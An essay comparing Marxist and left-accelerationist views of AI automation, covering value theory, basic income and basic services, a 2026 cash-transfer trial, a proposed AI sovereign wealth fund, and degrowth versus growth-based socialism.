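If value depended on abilities, a sufficiently advanced machine might acquire them. If it depends on a social relation, *Inhuman Power* can point out that most of the conditions it sets are social too, since its AGI must need a wage and sell its work to get one. Most economists outside the Marxist tradition do not think that profit comes only from labour, so they would see no puzzle. The expectation that full automation will end profit therefore holds only if Marx's theory is right and applies to humans alone.

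Another Marxist reply is that full automation will not arrive. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* argues, as Srnicek and Williams did, that cheap labour discourages employers from buying robots. But the cost of AI is falling faster than wages can. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about 13-fold a year.

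Evidence from 2026 shows that AI does much more of the work in software, but not that companies can manage without people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer did double, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, yet people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

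None of these figures measures employment. A firm whose programmers produce twice as much can dismiss half of them or write more software. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, opens with a software engineer whose colleagues keep asking why he doesn't give hard problems to the AI model Claude. When he does, it produces an impressive solution within minutes. He still has his job but feels replaceable. Lovely argues that AI companies have openly said they want to do away with human labour. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour in 2019 that job losses might come as a "slow tsunami", mixed up with ordinary booms and recessions. The evidence so far is compatible with that, but such slow losses would be hard to detect in their early years.

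### The river of fire

Even if the left could use capitalist AI, it would first have to win control of it. Dyer-Witheford thought this would mean crossing what William Morris called a "river of fire", a long period of social crisis. He told Mueller in 2015 that he found little about this period in the work of Paul Mason or "the accelerationists". He saw "a certain automatism" in their predictions, as if the new order would follow from the technology. He thought the revolutions of the twentieth century had shown how strongly events during the crisis shape the society that follows. A movement that wins power through civil war, for example, may go on governing by military command.

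The charge fits Bastani better than Srnicek and Williams. Gordon (2021), in *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, notes that Bastani calls his future "inevitable and near at hand" but also, almost on the same page, "a politics rather than some inevitable future". Srnicek and Williams never relied on technology to replace politics. They proposed a decades-long campaign to win support for their demands. Gordon considers their manifesto more sophisticated than Bastani's book because it treats technology and society as changing each other. Dyer-Witheford did not name Srnicek and Williams in his answer to Mueller.

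A narrower version of the charge does apply to Srnicek and Williams. Gordon picks out their claim that a basic income would "overturn" the imbalance of power between labour and capital. That imbalance is part of what makes an economy capitalist, so owners would probably resist its removal as they would a revolution. They could move their money abroad, stop investing or pay for the opposition's campaign. The Mont Pelerin Society, which Srnicek and Williams took as their model, did not have to overcome this resistance, because its programme suited the owners of wealth. Srnicek and Williams explain how an idea might become popular better than they explain how a government could survive carrying it out.

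Dyer-Witheford was just as critical of writers who offer no strategy. He told Mueller that writers in communisation theory, the current associated with Bernes's journal *Endnotes*, refuse to describe any path short of immediately abolishing production for sale. He thought that they "exempt themselves from doing some hard work", since few people will risk a revolution without some provisional idea of where it leads. On this point he is closer to Srnicek and Williams than to Bernes. His suggestions included new organisations for insecure workers, alliances between rival parts of the left, more caution about organising online, and better preparation for a crisis than the left had made before 2008.

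In 2019 he also listed for DigiLabour seven kinds of conflict over AI that had already begun, including warehouse staff and delivery riders resisting management by algorithm, technology workers protesting against military contracts, and campaigns against facial recognition and biased hiring software. He acknowledged that none of these movements necessarily made opposition to capitalist AI its central demand, but thought an employment crisis might intensify them. If jobs disappear as slowly as he expected, there may be no single crisis to bring these movements together.

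## Basic income and Dyer-Witheford's alternatives to it

In *Cyber-Marx*, Dyer-Witheford counted a guaranteed income among the measures that would strain capitalism from within. Twenty years later, he thought a basic income in an economy run on capitalist AI would leave people powerless. Srnicek and Williams, by contrast, expect a basic income to shift power towards workers.

### The power to refuse a job

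Srnicek and Williams (2015), in *Inventing the Future*, set three conditions for a basic income. The payment must be enough to live on, because a smaller one would mostly subsidise businesses. Everyone must get it without a means test, which removes the stigma of claiming and officials' power to discipline claimants. It must also add to the welfare state. The conservative version, which they want the left to avoid "at all costs", replaces public services with a lump sum and leaves people to buy those services on the market.

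Politicians as different as Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter tried to pass versions of basic income in the United States. Srnicek and Williams consider it radical because of its effect at work. Most people must take some job to live, and employers can rely on that. With a basic income, a worker could turn down a job that was dangerous, dull or badly paid, and could strike with less worry about lost wages. They compare this to full employment, which the economist Michał Kalecki thought owners would always resist because workers fear dismissal less when other jobs are easy to find. Under a basic income, unpleasant jobs would have to pay more, and pleasant ones could pay less. Women who look after children or relatives without a wage would have money of their own and could afford to leave a bad relationship.

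Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that "AI plus UBI" had become the standard formula of post-work politics. He and his co-authors thought it would produce "an entirely disempowered proletariat". Marx used "proletariat" for people who own nothing they could live on and so must work for others. Under "AI plus UBI", these people would still have to buy what they needed, "at the mercy of a capitalism now endowed with god-like powers". If every adult received £1,500 a month and a few companies' machines made most goods, people could choose between the companies' products but would have no say over what the companies made. If rents then rose by £200, they would have no job from which to earn the difference.

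The criticism that people would still have to buy everything is not quite fair to Srnicek and Williams, who want public services as well as a basic income. They also accept that their programme would leave capitalism in place. The two sides still disagree about whether people could use a basic income to go further. Neither side puts it this way, but they seem to have different stages of automation in mind, because refusing to work gives people bargaining power only while employers want them to work.

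A basic income raises the lowest wage a worker will accept, and employers may have to pay that wage as long as machines cost more. Once a machine costs less, an employer loses nothing when a worker refuses to work for less.

Srnicek and Williams write that there is "little to distinguish full employment from full unemployment", since both make workers hard to find. This is true only if employers still want the people who choose to stay at home. The programme itself would tend to reduce that demand, because more expensive labour encourages automation. Workers would have most leverage in the early years, and would need to use it then to win something more permanent than cash. Even software companies still need their programmers, so Srnicek and Williams describe today's economy better, while Dyer-Witheford describes one that may come.

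People who lost the power to strike could still vote, and pensioners in many rich countries have protected their incomes that way. But the taxes that pay for pensions come largely from people in work, and a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have to worry much more about upsetting those companies.

In *Marx, Communism, and Basic Income*, Kandiyali argues that Marxists must settle what Marx meant by communism before they can decide whether a basic income would help bring it about. One version is the freedom to live and work as one likes, which a basic income plainly supports. Srnicek and Williams appeal to something like this version when they quote Marx's line about hunting in the morning and fishing in the afternoon. A basic income does much less for someone like Dyer-Witheford, who wants people to collectively control what the economy produces.

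### Free services instead of cash

The objection applies less to Bastani, whose programme relies on universal basic services. In *The left should champion universal basic services, not UBI*, Bastani (2023) preferred them to cash. He supported an English pilot as a test of whether people need work to be happy. The pilot planned to pay 30 people £1,600 a month for two years, but paying that much to all 38 million working-age adults would cost £730 billion a year.

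Bastani acknowledged that nobody was proposing to do so, and turned to a cheaper scheme that the pressure group Compass had modelled in 2016. It would pay working-age adults £244 a month and add more than £170 billion a year to public spending. Child poverty would fall from 16 to 10 percent, and pensioner poverty would barely change. For the same money, Bastani argued, Britain could have free higher education, a national care service, free public transport, public broadband and far more social housing. He also thought that cutting carbon emissions needs planning, because a government can build electric buses and well-insulated homes but cannot plan what people will buy with a basic income.

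The argument about planning is stronger than the one about cost. Bastani doesn't price the services separately, and lifting more than a third of poor children out of poverty is a large effect to dismiss. Basic services are also not always universal. *From basic services to public luxury* (Jones, 2025) traces the term to the Institute for Global Prosperity, which listed food, housing, health care, education, legal services, transport and internet access. Jones quotes an earlier post by the head of the Autonomy Institute, who pointed out that housing would go first to those most in need under the original proposal.

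Free services address part of Dyer-Witheford's objection, because people who travel free and live in public housing pay less of their income to private owners. But these services don't change who owns the machines, so a city could still end up renting the AI that runs its buses.

### What a large cash trial found

Two American non-profits have tested what people do with regular cash. They randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. The participants were between 21 and 40, and their average household income was about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40 percent.

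*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in work, and their yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower. They used most of the extra time for leisure. Their sense of well-being improved in the first year, then fell back to the comparison group's level.

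People used the money to work a little less, as Srnicek and Williams would expect, but they did not get better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked about pay, benefits, stability and daily conditions, found no improvement overall, and could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. People without work remained so for 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months, but the longer search did not lead to better work.

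Srnicek and Williams hoped that people would spend some of their free time on politics, but *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, from the same trial, reports no effect on political participation. In interviews for OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on political attitudes, almost all recipients said that the money had not changed how politically involved they were. Parents seem to have gained more, though their children's test scores hardly changed. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2025) on families reports that single parents worked 2.6 fewer hours a week, and that one mother of three turned down a more stressful promotion so that she could be emotionally present for her children.

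Even so, the trial provides little evidence about whether a basic income would change the balance of power at work. The payment of $12,000 a year was not enough to live on, and recipients knew it would end. The effect on employers also depends on how many people receive the payments. An employer in Dallas who lost one applicant could hire another, but if everyone in the city could refuse bad jobs, employers might have to improve them. Vivalt and colleagues say the effects of a programme on that scale need further research. The source of the money may matter too, since OpenResearch suggests that government payments could change people's politics when they credit the government for them.

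A bigger trial would solve some of these problems. It still could not show who would hold power in an automated economy, because it would change people's incomes but not their employers, their landlords or the ownership of AI.

### Who would own the companies

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in the US Senate to change that ownership. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of the country's largest AI companies, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reports that it would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. They would hand over stock instead of cash. According to Newsday, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

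Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to earn 5 percent a year, or $350 billion, enough to pay every American about $1,000 a year. The trial paid that much every month. A payment of $1,000 a year is too small to let anyone refuse a job, so the votes matter more than the money. OpenAI has also called for a public wealth fund, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, so support for a fund does not by itself distinguish socialists from AI companies.

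The bill partly meets Dyer-Witheford's objection, because shares, unlike a cash payment, can give their owners influence over what a company does. But a commission of seven appointees would cast the fund's votes. The commission would also have a reason to let AI companies replace workers, because the fund would gain if doing so made the companies more profitable. In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69 percent supported making the companies give half their stock to a public fund.

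Dyer-Witheford would take away the owners' control altogether. At the end of their 2025 book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni call for taking the big technology companies away from "billionaire owners, venture capitalists and financial speculators" and putting "communal, planetary decision-making" in their place. They do not say there who would expropriate the companies or whether the owners would be compensated. According to Bozkurt, *Inhuman Power* had already proposed new forms of collective property and a role for workers and other subordinate groups in making and regulating AI. In 2019 Dyer-Witheford also wanted democratic control over workplaces and over what scientists and engineers work on.

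Shorter working hours would suit such a programme, since people who owned the machines together could use higher productivity to work less. But Dyer-Witheford did not call for shorter hours in the DigiLabour interview. Srnicek and Williams make the detailed case for them and want a three-day weekend.

### Growth and the split between the co-authors

Dyer-Witheford and his two co-authors on *Inhuman Power* agree that basic income is not enough, but disagree about what kind of communism they want. He told DigiLabour that some of his co-authors were interested in a communist transhumanism, which would presumably put the technology for extending human abilities under common ownership. He preferred degrowth, a planned reduction of production and energy use in rich economies, together with redistribution. He called this a personal opinion he had not fully worked out with the others. Khreiche nevertheless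 finds the book's conclusion more hopeful about degrowth and radical ecosocialism than about basic income, and complains that it treats ecology only briefly.

Dyer-Witheford's argument concerns AI as well as the climate. He thinks that if socialists also want unlimited growth, they will find it hard to avoid the accelerationists' conclusions. They would need ever more AI, both to raise output and to repair the environmental damage from growth. He expects this to end in people making themselves obsolete. That last step is the weakest, because people with democratic control of a growing economy could decide to stay in charge of its machines. His worry is more convincing for an economy in which competition determines whether they do.

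The ecological argument is partly arithmetic. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Unless the energy needed for each unit of output halves in that time, total energy use rises, and the same problem returns over the next 23 years. Cheap clean energy could make the extra use less harmful, but in a 2023 discussion Dyer-Witheford, Hansen and Leonardi doubted that capitalism would manage the change to it. Dyer-Witheford said that solar and wind power had become much cheaper, but that continued fossil fuel extraction had largely outpaced the benefit. He also feared that a successful green capitalism would treat renewable energy as a licence to use up the rest of nature.

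He raised with the others an objection by the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, who dislikes the word "degrowth" because at least two billion people live in misery and need more than they have. Emanuele Leonardi, an Italian Marxist, replied that this is a reason for rich countries and households to consume less, which would free resources for poor ones.

The accelerationists also take the climate seriously. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, calls climate breakdown Bastani's "overriding concern". Srnicek and Williams want rising productivity to shorten working hours instead of increasing output, which is close to a degrowth position. Bastani is further from degrowth because he expects clean energy to make abundance possible, while Dyer-Witheford thinks the rich world must use less.

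### The biocommunist plan and its critics

Dyer-Witheford first used the word "biocommunism" in the early 2000s, when he was more hopeful about technology. In *A Spectre Haunts the Planet*, the preface to their book, Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni (2025) now use it for repurposing digital networks to serve equality and ecological sustainability. They call this a "revolutionary bet", just as Srnicek and Williams had called their own plan for reusing capitalist technology a wager. Dyer-Witheford comes closer to them here than his criticism would suggest. The main difference is that he and Mularoni do not treat economic growth as an overriding aim.

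Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni's plan would use computers to coordinate production without a single central planner. It would account for both the work that keeps digital networks running and the networks' ecological impact. For example, a region that had to divide a fixed supply of electricity between hospitals, homes and a data centre would also count the power used by the planning software. Some activities could grow while others shrank. AI would train on different data for different problems, with priority given to medical, social and ecological care. They also allow that if AI became a form of intelligent life, people might let harmless systems develop without serving any human purpose, because "no intelligence should be enslaved to writing advertisements for JPMorgan".

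In the 2023 discussion, Dyer-Witheford listed some harder measures: a maximum income, worldwide energy rationing, consumption taxes on the rich and changes in diet. He thought these might do more than inventions that arrive too late or not at all, though he did not rule out new technology.

In *Poor Circulation*, a mostly favourable review in *Critical Inquiry*, Sansom (2026) finds the plan "too neat" and says it overlooks possible bias in software that distributes resources and labour. This problem is serious, and Dyer-Witheford himself raised it about capitalist AI in 2019. Training the software on different data might help, but even under collective ownership, someone must still decide how to weigh a warm home against a hospital scanner.

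Sansom also complains that the book blurs the difference between Apple, which sells physical products, and companies such as Meta, which fit the book's account of capitalism much better. The difference would matter in a takeover, because a government that seized Meta would get its data centres and software, while one that seized Apple would still depend on foreign factories to make the phones.

Dyer-Witheford criticised the accelerationists for neglecting the "river of fire" between capitalism and a better society. His own plan has a similar gap. Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni describe the crisis, including clashes between left and right and states' use of AI against rebels, and they reject the idea that history is bound to turn out well. But they say much less about how a movement would win, or how it would keep supplying food and electricity while it replaced the market. In 2019 Dyer-Witheford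 imagined an alliance between the climate activists of Extinction Rebellion and two French movements, the *gilets jaunes* and the *gilets noirs*, the second made up of undocumented migrants. He admitted that the examples were controversial. The *gilets jaunes* first protested against a rise in fuel tax, which suggests it would be hard to unite them with climate activists behind energy rationing.

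In the 2023 discussion, Bue Rübner Hansen said that showing that an end to growth is necessary and desirable "does not prove that an orderly phase-out of growth is possible". Capitalism depends on growth, so ending growth would bring turmoil, and most people associate growth with jobs, wages and welfare. Degrowth is harder to campaign for than Srnicek and Williams's programme because it asks many people in rich countries to consume less, while Srnicek and Williams can offer voters more money and free time. Hansen thought degrowth could win mass support only alongside measures such as taking wealth from the rich and bringing housing, land and utilities into common ownership. Some of these measures overlap with Bastani's programme of public housing and energy, so that programme might be an easier starting point for Dyer-Witheford's movement than rationing.
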